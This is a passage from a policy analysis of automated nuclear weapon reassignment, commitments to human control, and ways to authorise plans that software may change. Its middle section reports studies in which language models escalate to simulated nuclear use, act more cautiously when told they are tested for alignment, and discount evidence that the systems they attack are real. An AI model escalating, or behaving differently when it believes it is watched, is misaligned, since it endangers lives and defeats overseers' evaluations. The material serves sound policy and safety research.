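|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
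| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases simulated accidents turned GPT-5.2's less extreme actions into all-out war.

The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual use. Payne counts every action scored 450 or higher as tactical use, but that range appears to include a "Strategic Nuclear Threat", scored 850, which is only a threat. The paper gives 95 per cent for both tactical use and nuclear signalling, and the university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), adds to the confusion by using the figure for signalling in its headline and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

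The game's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Payne suggests that the models' training may explain why they never made concessions, but these rules could also explain it.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Anyone who wanted a language model to help reassign weapons would still have to test it under time pressure, because missile failures during an attack leave little time to reassign weapons.

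Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. They suggest that models escalate because their training texts contain much about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is hard to establish why a model behaves as it does.

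Another experiment found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 76 escalation scenarios with five possible answers each. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Each scenario was a single question, with no opponent and nothing to win.

Part of the gap comes from the studies' different counting methods. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. Deadlines, rewards for escalation and opponents that fight back could account for much of the rest.

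Neither study shows how an optimiser would behave. An optimiser assigns the weapons it has to the targets it is given. It does not decide whether to start a nuclear war, and it cannot lose patience or bluff. If it uses too many weapons, the people who stated the problem left out a limit or penalty. The Norland error could occur in software without a language model, and passing Payne's test would not prevent it.

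The studies matter if staff use a language model to propose or rank plans. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found a significant risk that language models would suggest unlawful strikes when assisting with military planning.

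A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

A model's answer can also depend on the language it reasons in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) framed a nuclear decision as a board game in which the opponent could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so translating the question is not a dependable safeguard.

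Testing may change how a model behaves. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 21 to 7. A model could therefore look cautious in an obvious safety test and behave less cautiously in use. A model could also mistake a real situation for a test. In cybersecurity tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

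A language model could also translate a commander's words into rules for an optimiser. If the commander says "keep Norland out of it", the model might forbid strikes on Norland but not flights over it. The optimiser would follow the faulty rule exactly. Staff could reduce this risk by having the model translate the instruction several times, comparing the results and reading the final rules themselves.

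### What formal verification can guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a written rule for every possible input, which testing a few thousand cases cannot do. For an assignment program, a proof could establish that no weapon ever has two targets, that no target gets more weapons than its limit, and that nothing changes after a cut-off time.

Verifying a whole optimiser is difficult because its code is long and complicated. A simpler approach is to write a small program that checks every plan before it goes to the missile crews, and to verify only that program. Checking whether a plan breaks a rule is quick, even though finding the best plan may take a long calculation. If the checker rejects a plan, the system can fall back on an option that staff approved earlier, such as leaving Kestrel without a replacement.

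The checker can also examine plans from a language model, whose behaviour is much harder to verify. It would reject any plan that broke a written rule, however persuasive the model's explanation, but a plan that passed could still be unwise. For example, if nobody had written a rule about Norland, the checker would approve a flight over it.

Engineers can sometimes prove narrow claims about a learned model, such as that small changes in brightness will not alter its label for a particular image. They cannot prove that the label is right, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes a building a command post. A proof also does not guarantee that the inputs are correct. A checker may confirm that the calculated fallout is below the limit even though the calculation used the wrong wind data.

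The false report about Weapon 2 shows why the wording of a rule matters. Suppose the rule allows only one weapon to be assigned to the airfield. When the program records Weapon 2 as failed and assigns Weapon 1 to the airfield, its records show one weapon there. The checker approves the plan, and the proof that the plan follows the rule is correct, but two warheads arrive because Weapon 2 had not failed.

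A better rule would let Weapon 1 take over the airfield only after a crew had locked Weapon 2 so that it could not launch. Without confirmation of the lock, Weapon 1 would stay assigned to the harbour. In the example, the result is one point worse than under the original rule if Weapon 2 has failed, and 6.2 points better if it has not. The proof would still depend on the lock working and the confirmation being genuine, which engineers have to establish by testing the equipment.

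## What existing commitments to human control cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. None of the promises explicitly covers reassigning weapons to different targets during an attack, so whether they restrict it depends on their wording.

Each commitment's wording can be tested against the Kestrel case, in which Missile 7 fails after the President has ordered the strike. A program, working within limits that people set beforehand, then moves Missile 15 from the coastal radar station to the buried command post Kestrel. Nobody reviews the change, and the crew launches Missile 15 under the President's original order.

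A commitment to human control forbids automated assignment and reassignment of nuclear weapons to targets if it requires a person to approve those assignments. It allows the automation if other human acts, such as the President's order or the crew's launch, are enough to satisfy it. A commitment that covers only some other act does not address the automation.

### Deciding to use nuclear weapons

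The narrowest commitments cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting adds "instead of AI" after "human control".

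In the test case, the President decided to use nuclear weapons before Missile 7 failed, so the understanding does not cover the later switch of a warhead from the radar station to Kestrel. Someone could argue that the switch is a new decision to use a nuclear weapon, but the two presidents spoke of "the decision" as a single act, and neither government has published a definition broad enough to include a change of target.

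The understanding rests on the two governments' accounts of the meeting, not on a treaty. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply such promises.

India's wording is broader. Its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Those decisions include choosing a missile for Kestrel, but India could say that people control them by setting the program's limits. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, without defining "meaningful".

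### Initiating use and executing the order

American commitments also cover what happens after the President decides. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

On an ordinary reading, this commitment forbids the program's change. Moving Missile 15 determines where a nuclear warhead explodes and leaves the radar station standing, so it is hard to deny that the move is critical to executing the order. Officials might still treat it as a technical detail. Jackson, for example, presumed in 1982 that the President would never hear about the replacement of a failed weapon.

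The meaning of "in the loop" could also allow a computer to assign missiles to targets without breaking the 2022 promise. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is in the loop if a weapon system requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". People selected Kestrel, and the President authorised the strike on it. The definition does not require a person to choose which missile is used.

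The Trump administration has not formally replaced the 2022 review. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that the administration planned no new review and praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). Two days later, he told a House committee that the Pentagon was "thinking about a nuclear strategy".

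In its newest wording, from a May 2026 report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promises always to keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use. This omits the words "all actions critical to" from the 2022 wording, though the drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence, and the Arms Control Association describes the new text as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy. The 2022 wording probably requires a person to be involved in the reassignment itself, while under the 2026 wording it may be enough that a human crew launches Missile 15, because the crew is executing the decision.

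Congress protects a similar action in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section sets a US policy that AI "should not compromise" a long-standing requirement for "positive human actions" when the forces execute the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The two people who launch Missile 15 perform such actions, so the quoted words allow the change. Section 1638 is law, but this wording states a policy and does not ban any particular kind of software.

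In an August 2022 working paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. This probably forbids the change, for the same reason as the American review of that year. The promise is slightly wider than the American review because it covers any decision "concerning" nuclear use, not only decisions to start or end it. It would cover a decision to strike Kestrel and the radar station but spare a nearby port.

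France referred to this commitment again in its report to the 2026 treaty conference. The same formula appears in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which all three countries and Pakistan endorsed. The first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 also included the formula, as Shanahan points out, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

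### Selecting targets

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It applies to weapons in general and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An officer could argue that setting the program's limits in advance meets this standard, or that a person must approve each change. The directive is also an internal rule, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

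The 2012 definition of "in the loop" allows the program to swap missiles between Kestrel and the radar station, because both were on a list of targets that people had chosen. If it had sent Missile 15 to a mobile launcher that a satellite had just found, no person would have selected that target, and the system would no longer have a human in the loop.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over the lethal use of force. By July 2026, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December. Automated reassignment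 could easily meet a requirement for human authority over lethal force, because the President exercised that authority by ordering the strike.

A proposal from outside government directly addresses targeting. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that nuclear-armed states should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for war plans, or for "adaptive nuclear targeting" once a nuclear war has begun. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, offers this as one example of what a binding agreement might contain. Such a rule would forbid the move of Missile 15 if the program counted as AI.

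That condition matters because ordinary optimisation software can choose the replacement. A government could exempt such a program from a ban on AI by calling it a calculator. Section 1638 has the same gap. The 2022 promises by the United States and its allies do not depend on what kind of program makes the change, so they would cover a simple optimiser as well as a language model.

### Human control in general

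Some governments promise human control without saying which act a person must perform. Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 guarantees that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". "At all times" would include the minutes after an order. But the country's leaders could keep political control by ordering the attack, setting the program's limits and retaining the power to stop further launches. The British wording probably allows automated assignment and reassignment.

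China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". If China's leaders had authorised a program to change assignments within limits, a change within those limits would be authorised, so this wording probably also allows the reassignment.

Russia told the 2026 treaty conference in a report that it ensures a "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons, and that its highest leaders exercise strict oversight. The newsletter essay *Messages from Moscow* welcomes this as the first such Russian statement its author knows of, and quotes a reminder in the report that Russia's president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not settle the test case, because humans could have a decisive role in the field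 as a whole while software makes many smaller choices.

Russia has also resisted more exact language. In December 2024, it objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but "decisive role" has no clear definition either.

The United Nations General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command in 2025, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

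The demand allows the program to reassign Missile 15 as long as people oversee the system. The second passage would forbid this only if choosing a missile's target counts as a decision on the use of nuclear weapons. The resolution is mainly concerned with "the most sensitive and critical stages such as decision to launch", which suggests a narrower meaning that excludes choosing targets.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and every nuclear-armed state voted against this one or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Those states include the United States, China, France and Britain, even though the resolution mentions the Biden–Xi affirmation and the French and British policy.

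The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. That June, governments met in Geneva for the first UN discussion devoted to military AI, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Kimball found the discussion inconclusive. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

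The table sorts the main wordings by the act they protect. A text appears twice if it protects more than one.

| Protected act | Where the wording appears | May the program move Missile 15 without review? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Not addressed |
| Initiating use | UN resolution, 2025 | Probably yes, because the President initiated the attack |
| Initiating use and executing the order | US posture review, 2022 | Probably no |
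| Initiating use and executing the order | US report, 2026 | Probably yes, if a crew launches |
| Executing the order | Section 1638, 2024 | Yes, if a crew launches |
| Executing the order | United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Probably no |
| Selecting targets | Pentagon definition, 2012 | Yes, because people chose both targets |
| No particular act | Britain, 2022; China, 2025; UN resolution, 2025 | Probably yes, within limits that people set and oversee |
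| No particular act | Russia, 2026 | Unclear |

An authorized officer's approval on a screen would have satisfied all of these wordings, even if the officer did not have enough time or information to judge the change. The wordings differ only in whether they allow a program to act without waiting for approval.

### The case for promises that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders could hardly verify any of these promises, because assignment software is easy to hide. Supporters give several reasons for making them anyway.

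Shanahan thinks formal agreements are unlikely soon, but warns that a country could destabilise a crisis merely by seeming to reduce human oversight of its nuclear decisions. Shanahan therefore wants leaders to state publicly that people will oversee and control every aspect of nuclear use. Such a statement will not convince a hostile government on its own, but refusing to make one could confirm that government's fears.

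A promise can also influence the government that makes it. If the promise is public, an officer can cite it when refusing to install a program, and a legislator can ask whether the program complies. These checks matter more as the use of AI grows. Admiral Correll of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning, used to analyse large amounts of data, were "now integral" to the command's mission.

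*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes strengthening the promises with independent audits and regular reports on how each country uses AI in nuclear operations. Nuclear-armed states could also hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Reports would at least force a country to say whether "human control" covers a case like Missile 15, though they would not prove that the country was telling the truth.

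An unverified promise is easier to trust when the government making it has little reason to break it. Leaders rarely want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so when they promise to keep that decision in human hands, they are mostly promising to do what they would do anyway. They have more reason to automate reassignment. In the earlier example of the mobile launcher Heron, removing the ten minutes for choosing a missile and approving the change saved the attacker 19 of 64 warheads, so a government that secretly broke a promise to review each change would gain a real advantage.

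### Lin's case for national measures

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, distinguishes the risk that an opponent's AI may threaten a country's nuclear forces from the risk that the country's own AI may make mistakes. A country can reduce the second risk on its own, but restraining an opponent would require an agreement.

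Lin considers agreements of the first kind very unlikely. Each rival would have to give up useful capabilities, some of them civilian, with no reliable way to tell whether the others had done the same. The Biden–Xi understanding does not contradict this, because it required neither country to give up any system it was known to have.

Events since 2025 fit the forecast, though verification only partly explains them. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a firm commitment after opposition from countries including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that, a year earlier, the United States had objected to a broader UN resolution on military AI because it might lead to "centralized control over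 a critical technology". Better inspection methods would not have addressed that concern.

Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in a country's own software less risky. A use is more sensible the more of them it meets, although Lin doesn't think they can be added up on a single scale. For weapon assignment, the conditions distinguish planning in peacetime from changes during an attack.

| Condition | Assigning weapons months ahead | Moving Missile 15 during an attack |
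|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes, for example when matching vehicles to deliveries | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Hardly |
| People can check the output against known facts | Partly: the arithmetic, but not the value of a target | Partly, and with less certain reports |
| The system can work without the program | Yes, more slowly | Yes, by keeping the original assignments |
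| Someone can prevent the worst results of a failure | Yes, by correcting the plan | Only until launch |

Lin's approach would favour software for planning and discourage unsupervised changes during an attack. Kimball's proposed ban would rule out AI for both. The ban is simpler to state, but it would stop staff from using AI to find errors in a plan when they have months to examine the AI's advice.

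Kimball objects that national policies are too easy to change. The American wording changed between 2022 and 2026, which supports this objection whether or not anyone meant to weaken the promise. A treaty would be harder to change, but treaties also end, as New START did. Kimball also calls for national legislation, which would outlast a single administration's policy and could be passed without waiting for Russia or China.

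Lin also criticises the phrase "in the loop". A fully automated chain could process the warning data and present the leader with a single confident recommendation. The leader would be in the loop but would know only what the system had provided. Lin notes that it is also unclear whether "the loop" includes recommendations about targets. Lin prefers "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", which at least make people ask what the human is supposed to do, although the Pentagon directive shows that these phrases don't specify the answer.

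A national rule could be more exact than any of these phrases. For example, it could read: "After the President orders an attack, no program may change which weapon goes to which target until an authorised officer approves that change." The program could still propose Missile 15 for Kestrel, but the missile would keep its original target until the officer agreed. The rule would apply to every kind of software. Its military drawback is that if the officer could not be reached in the four minutes before launch, Missile 15 would go to the radar station and Kestrel would not be hit.

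## Whether a person can authorise a plan that an algorithm may change

Requiring an officer to approve every change can leave a target unstruck. A government could avoid this by having people approve changes before anyone knows which missile will fail. But the earlier they approve them, the less they know about the attack that will take place.

### Four things a person can approve

Suppose planners hold three missiles, numbered 21 to 23, in reserve during the strike on twenty targets. The President orders the attack, Missile 7 fails, and Kestrel, the buried command post, needs another missile. What the program may do next depends on what people have approved.

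| Arrangement | What people approve | What the program may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | The original plan, and later every single change | Propose a change |
| Substitution table | The original plan and a list of replacements, such as "if Missile 7 fails, Missile 21 takes Kestrel" | Apply the entry that fits the failure |
| Limits | The original plan and the rules that any changed plan must obey | Make any change that obeys the rules |
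| Aim only | A goal, such as "stop the enemy from commanding its missiles" | Choose both the targets and the weapons |

A program that follows a substitution table or stays within set limits has human-authorised autonomy. If a person must approve each change, the program only advises. If a person approves only an aim, the arrangement goes beyond human-authorised autonomy, because there are no limits for a changed plan to break.

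The arrangements differ greatly in how many plans a person approves at once. Suppose the table lets Missile 21 replace any one of Missiles 1 to 7, Missile 22 any one of 8 to 14, and Missile 23 any one of 15 to 20. Staff could easily read its 20 entries, which can combine into 447 changed plans. If the limits instead let any reserve missile replace any failed one, there are 60 possible replacements and 8,040 changed plans. If missiles that have not yet launched may also swap targets with one another, there are quintillions of changed plans. If the person approves only an aim, nobody can count the plans, because the program can add targets.

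Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. The assignment program is purely a decision-support system only if a person approves each change. If it instead follows a table or stays within limits, it still does not quite fit their description of an autonomous weapon, because people chose the twenty targets and a crew launches each missile.

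Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. That is more than the authority to change which targets weapons are assigned to, but the presidents gave it to officers, and how officers differ from a program depends on the arrangement.

If an officer must approve each change, only the officer has the authority to change the plan. A substitution table leaves little discretion to anyone, but an officer who heard that Kestrel's staff had surrendered might ask for new orders, whereas a program would still apply the entry.

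Giving a program limits is like giving an officer rules to work within. But an officer can interpret a rule by its purpose, refuse an unlawful order and face a court martial, and a program can do none of this. Engineers can, however, test a program on thousands of simulated failures, and it will not exceed its limits out of panic or zeal. Giving a program only an aim is like giving a general an objective, except that a general has spent a career learning what political leaders take for granted.

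### Arguments for approving changes in advance

Supporters can argue that the President has already made the grave decision, to use nuclear weapons, and that the program only carries it out. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that many countries already automate missile targeting, and they expect automation to help forces execute launch orders faithfully. On this view, a fault in Missile 7 obstructs the President's decision, and a program that finds another missile for Kestrel helps carry it out.

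This is convincing if the replacement has the same warhead, follows a similar path and arrives a few minutes later, but much less so if it would kill more people or alarm another country. Moving Missile 15 to Kestrel also gives up the radar station, which the President had ordered the forces to strike.

Supporters can also point out that waiting for a review may defeat the purpose of the order. If Missile 15 launches in four minutes, a five-minute review will finish too late. However, missing a deadline loses no more than the target is worth. In the earlier example, sending Missile 21 to Kestrel gains an expected 6.3 points. Suppose planners judge that they would lose 1,000 points if a change brought Norland, the nuclear-armed neighbour, into the war. An unreviewed change is then worthwhile only if the chance of that mistake is below 0.63 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of this, testers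 would need about 475 realistic cases with no such mistake.

Another argument is that people already approve plans they could not have worked out themselves. Computers helped choose the aim points for SIOP-63, and the Joint Chiefs approved a plan with thousands of weapons. But staff had months to inspect that plan. FAS (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a workshop on AI and nuclear command, similarly reports that presenters were less concerned about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure than about outputs for rapid decisions that nobody could check.

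If the algorithm can change the plan only within set limits, nobody sees the changed plan before the crew launches, but staff could examine the permitted plans beforehand. At one second per plan, a computer could estimate the deaths from all 8,040 in about two and a quarter hours. If there were too many plans to check individually, the optimiser could search for the permitted plan that would kill the most people. An adviser might then tell the President that the original plan would kill about 40,000 people and that no permitted change would raise this above 65,000. The President would be approving a known range of outcomes, although the figures would depend on the day's wind and the quality of the fallout model.

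### Arguments against it

Critics can reply that each assignment needs its own judgement of military need and civilian harm, and that a person who has weighed these for the radar station has not done so for Kestrel. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, in a 2021 article that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, want a "human in the loop" for targeting as well as for the use of nuclear weapons, because accountable people should make the moral judgement. Lin adds that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in decisions about using nuclear weapons. An officer who reviews a change can consider whether the attack has already done enough, which a program would not do.

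People can make some of these judgements beforehand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a division of labour that the researcher Cummings proposed in 2019 for autonomous weapons. People would decide whether, and under what conditions, a target is lawful, and the weapon would have to be more likely than a person to identify and attack the right target. In peacetime, a lawyer could examine all 20 entries in a substitution table. Showing that the program chooses better than an officer would be harder, since nobody has records of real nuclear attacks to test it on. The entries would also stay the same if the military gain from striking a target fell during the attack.

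A related objection is that nobody can foresee all the facts. To some extent this applies to every order to launch a ballistic missile, because the President approves an explosion that will happen up to half an hour later and cannot recall the missile. An advance decision can also include conditions. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes a proposal by the retired admiral James Winnefeld. While enemy missiles appeared to be approaching, the President would decide what the forces should do if nuclear explosions followed and the President died. The forces would act only after confirming several explosions and waiting some hours.

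Winnefeld's proposal concerns launch, not assignment, but planners could attach conditions to a substitution table in the same way. Those conditions would cover only situations that someone had anticipated. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation often lacks people's ability to react to events in their wider context.

Responsibility may also become harder to assign. Suppose the program sends Missile 21 over Norland and a wider war follows. The President approved the limits, a planner wrote them, an engineer built the program, and a crew reported the failure of Missile 7. Each can say that someone else made the fatal choice. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on AI and nuclear targeting, calls this the responsibility gap and argues that anyone with authority over targets must understand an AI system's abilities and limitations as well as those of human colleagues.

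One approach is to hold the person who sets the limits responsible for everything the program does within them. Commanders already answer for much that their subordinates do. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, argues that responsibility must match actual control, and that a sign-off counts only if the signer can exercise that control. A president with fifteen minutes to choose an option can hardly check a set of limits. The President could fairly answer for accepting the range of outcomes, and the senior planner for whether the limits keep the attack within that range.

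Finally, critics can argue that speed removes the chance to stop. Hruby and Miller find it hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed, though they are discussing automated retaliation. With reassignment, people can stop each missile until it launches. A program that keeps to the original timetable leaves them as much time to do so as before, and it could also relay an order to stop faster than a person could. But they have less time if the program launches reserve missiles as soon as it detects a failure.

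*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, proposes replacing "meaningful human control", which it defines as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, with "meaningful human command". The new standard is meant to ease the conflict between control and the benefits of autonomy. A commander who sets careful limits might meet it without watching each change to the plan. That may suit a patrol robot, whose commander can correct its orders after a mistake, but correcting the orders after a nuclear explosion would not undo the damage.

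These arguments still allow a president to authorise a plan that may change, provided that someone can say beforehand how bad the permitted changes could be. Staff can do this fairly easily for a substitution table. They can also do it for a plan that sets limits on the algorithm, if the limits are tight enough that staff can search the changes they permit. They cannot do it when the algorithm is given only an aim.

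### Where published positions fall

Few authors discuss reassignment after the President's order, so their positions on it must partly be inferred. Saltini and colleagues come closest to describing human approval of each change. They expect officers using adaptive targeting to see the target list together with the data behind each priority, and to be able to override the software. They do not argue that other arrangements would be wrong.

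In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) would let AI advise but not decide. Peters, who directs a security centre at the Heritage Foundation, imagines a model that predicts how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat such estimates as one input among several.

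Peters writes that humans should "never cede" authority over courses of action or target sets. This rules out approving only an aim and letting the program choose the targets. It may allow a program to move missiles among targets that people have chosen, unless such a move counts as a new course of action.

Shanahan is mainly concerned with launch and with AI's influence on the information leaders receive, but Shanahan's call for human oversight of every aspect of nuclear use would also cover reassignment. Shanahan wants people to set clear constraints on AI agents, and warns that enforcing what an agent must not do will be far harder than directing it towards a task. That would be a serious problem for limits on reassignment if the program were an agent that could act across many military networks. The problem is smaller for an ordinary optimiser, because a separate checking program can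 reject its plans.

Hruby and Miller discuss the choice of targets most directly. They imagine a system that uses live sensor data just before launch to pick the plan most likely to succeed, or the one that would achieve the most important military objectives. They treat this as an extension of automated retaliation, in which a machine also helps to ensure the launch. They consider that the riskiest use of AI in NC3, but think the same analysis could be useful for offering options to people. Their paper therefore supports software that proposes assignments, but does not settle whether a program may change them after a president has ordered the attack.

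### Whether automation makes threats more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz investigate another possible reason to automate. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up some freedom to back down, which could make the threat more believable.

Survey experiments in Britain tested this. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In the human-controlled version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence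 had confirmed that the system was switched on.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 12 points higher if automated | Lower if automated | 13 points higher if automated |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher if automated | No significant difference | Higher if automated |
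| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower if automated | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, and 11 per cent strongly opposed defying the human-controlled one. The wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because it stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies. Each member of the public saw only one of the two explicit threats, while the Members of Parliament saw both in random order.

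The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. In a 2026 article on the results, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against building such systems. They also note that a real government would struggle to prove that it had automated anything, whereas the survey told people that it had.

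The experiment is about launch, and automated targeting is left to future research. The result probably does not apply to reassignment. Under a substitution table or limits, the President still has to order the attack, so an enemy who doubts that the President would do so has as much reason to doubt it as before. Reassignment might influence an enemy who expects to destroy so much of the command system that an order would achieve little, because it would make retaliation look more effective. It would not make a president look more willing to order retaliation. The surveys did not test whether reassignment has this effect.

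### Five test cases

The differences between the arrangements become clearer when something goes wrong.

| What happens | Approval of each change | Substitution table | Limits | Aim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement has a much higher yield | The officer can refuse | Staff can delete the entry beforehand | The program goes ahead unless there is a yield limit | The program may prefer the larger warhead |
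| The replacement would cross Norland | The officer can refuse | Staff can delete the entry beforehand | The program goes ahead unless there is a rule about paths | The program ignores Norland unless the aim covers it |
| Replacements use up the reserve in a limited strike | The officer can refuse | The program uses only the missiles listed | The program may use the whole reserve unless there is a cap | The program may use every missile |
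| An order to stop arrives midway | The officer approves no more changes | The program continues until the order reaches it | The program continues until the order reaches it | The program continues until the order reaches it |
| The target has moved beside a town | The officer can refuse | The program strikes the old location, if the entry gives coordinates | The program may strike beside the town unless there is a limit on deaths | The program may strike beside the town |

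The first column assumes that the officer has the right facts and enough time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, lists what a reviewer needs: information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. It argues that routine approval offers little protection without these. An officer with 40 seconds and a screen that doesn't show flight paths may do worse than staff who studied a table for a month.

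Suppose Missile 7 carries a 100-kiloton warhead and the only replacement carries 800 kilotons. A program that only maximises damage expectancy would rank the larger warhead higher. But the distance at which a blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so eight times the yield doubles that distance and quadruples the area within it. If the population is spread evenly around Kestrel, about four times as many people are inside that area, so the original legal approval may no longer apply.

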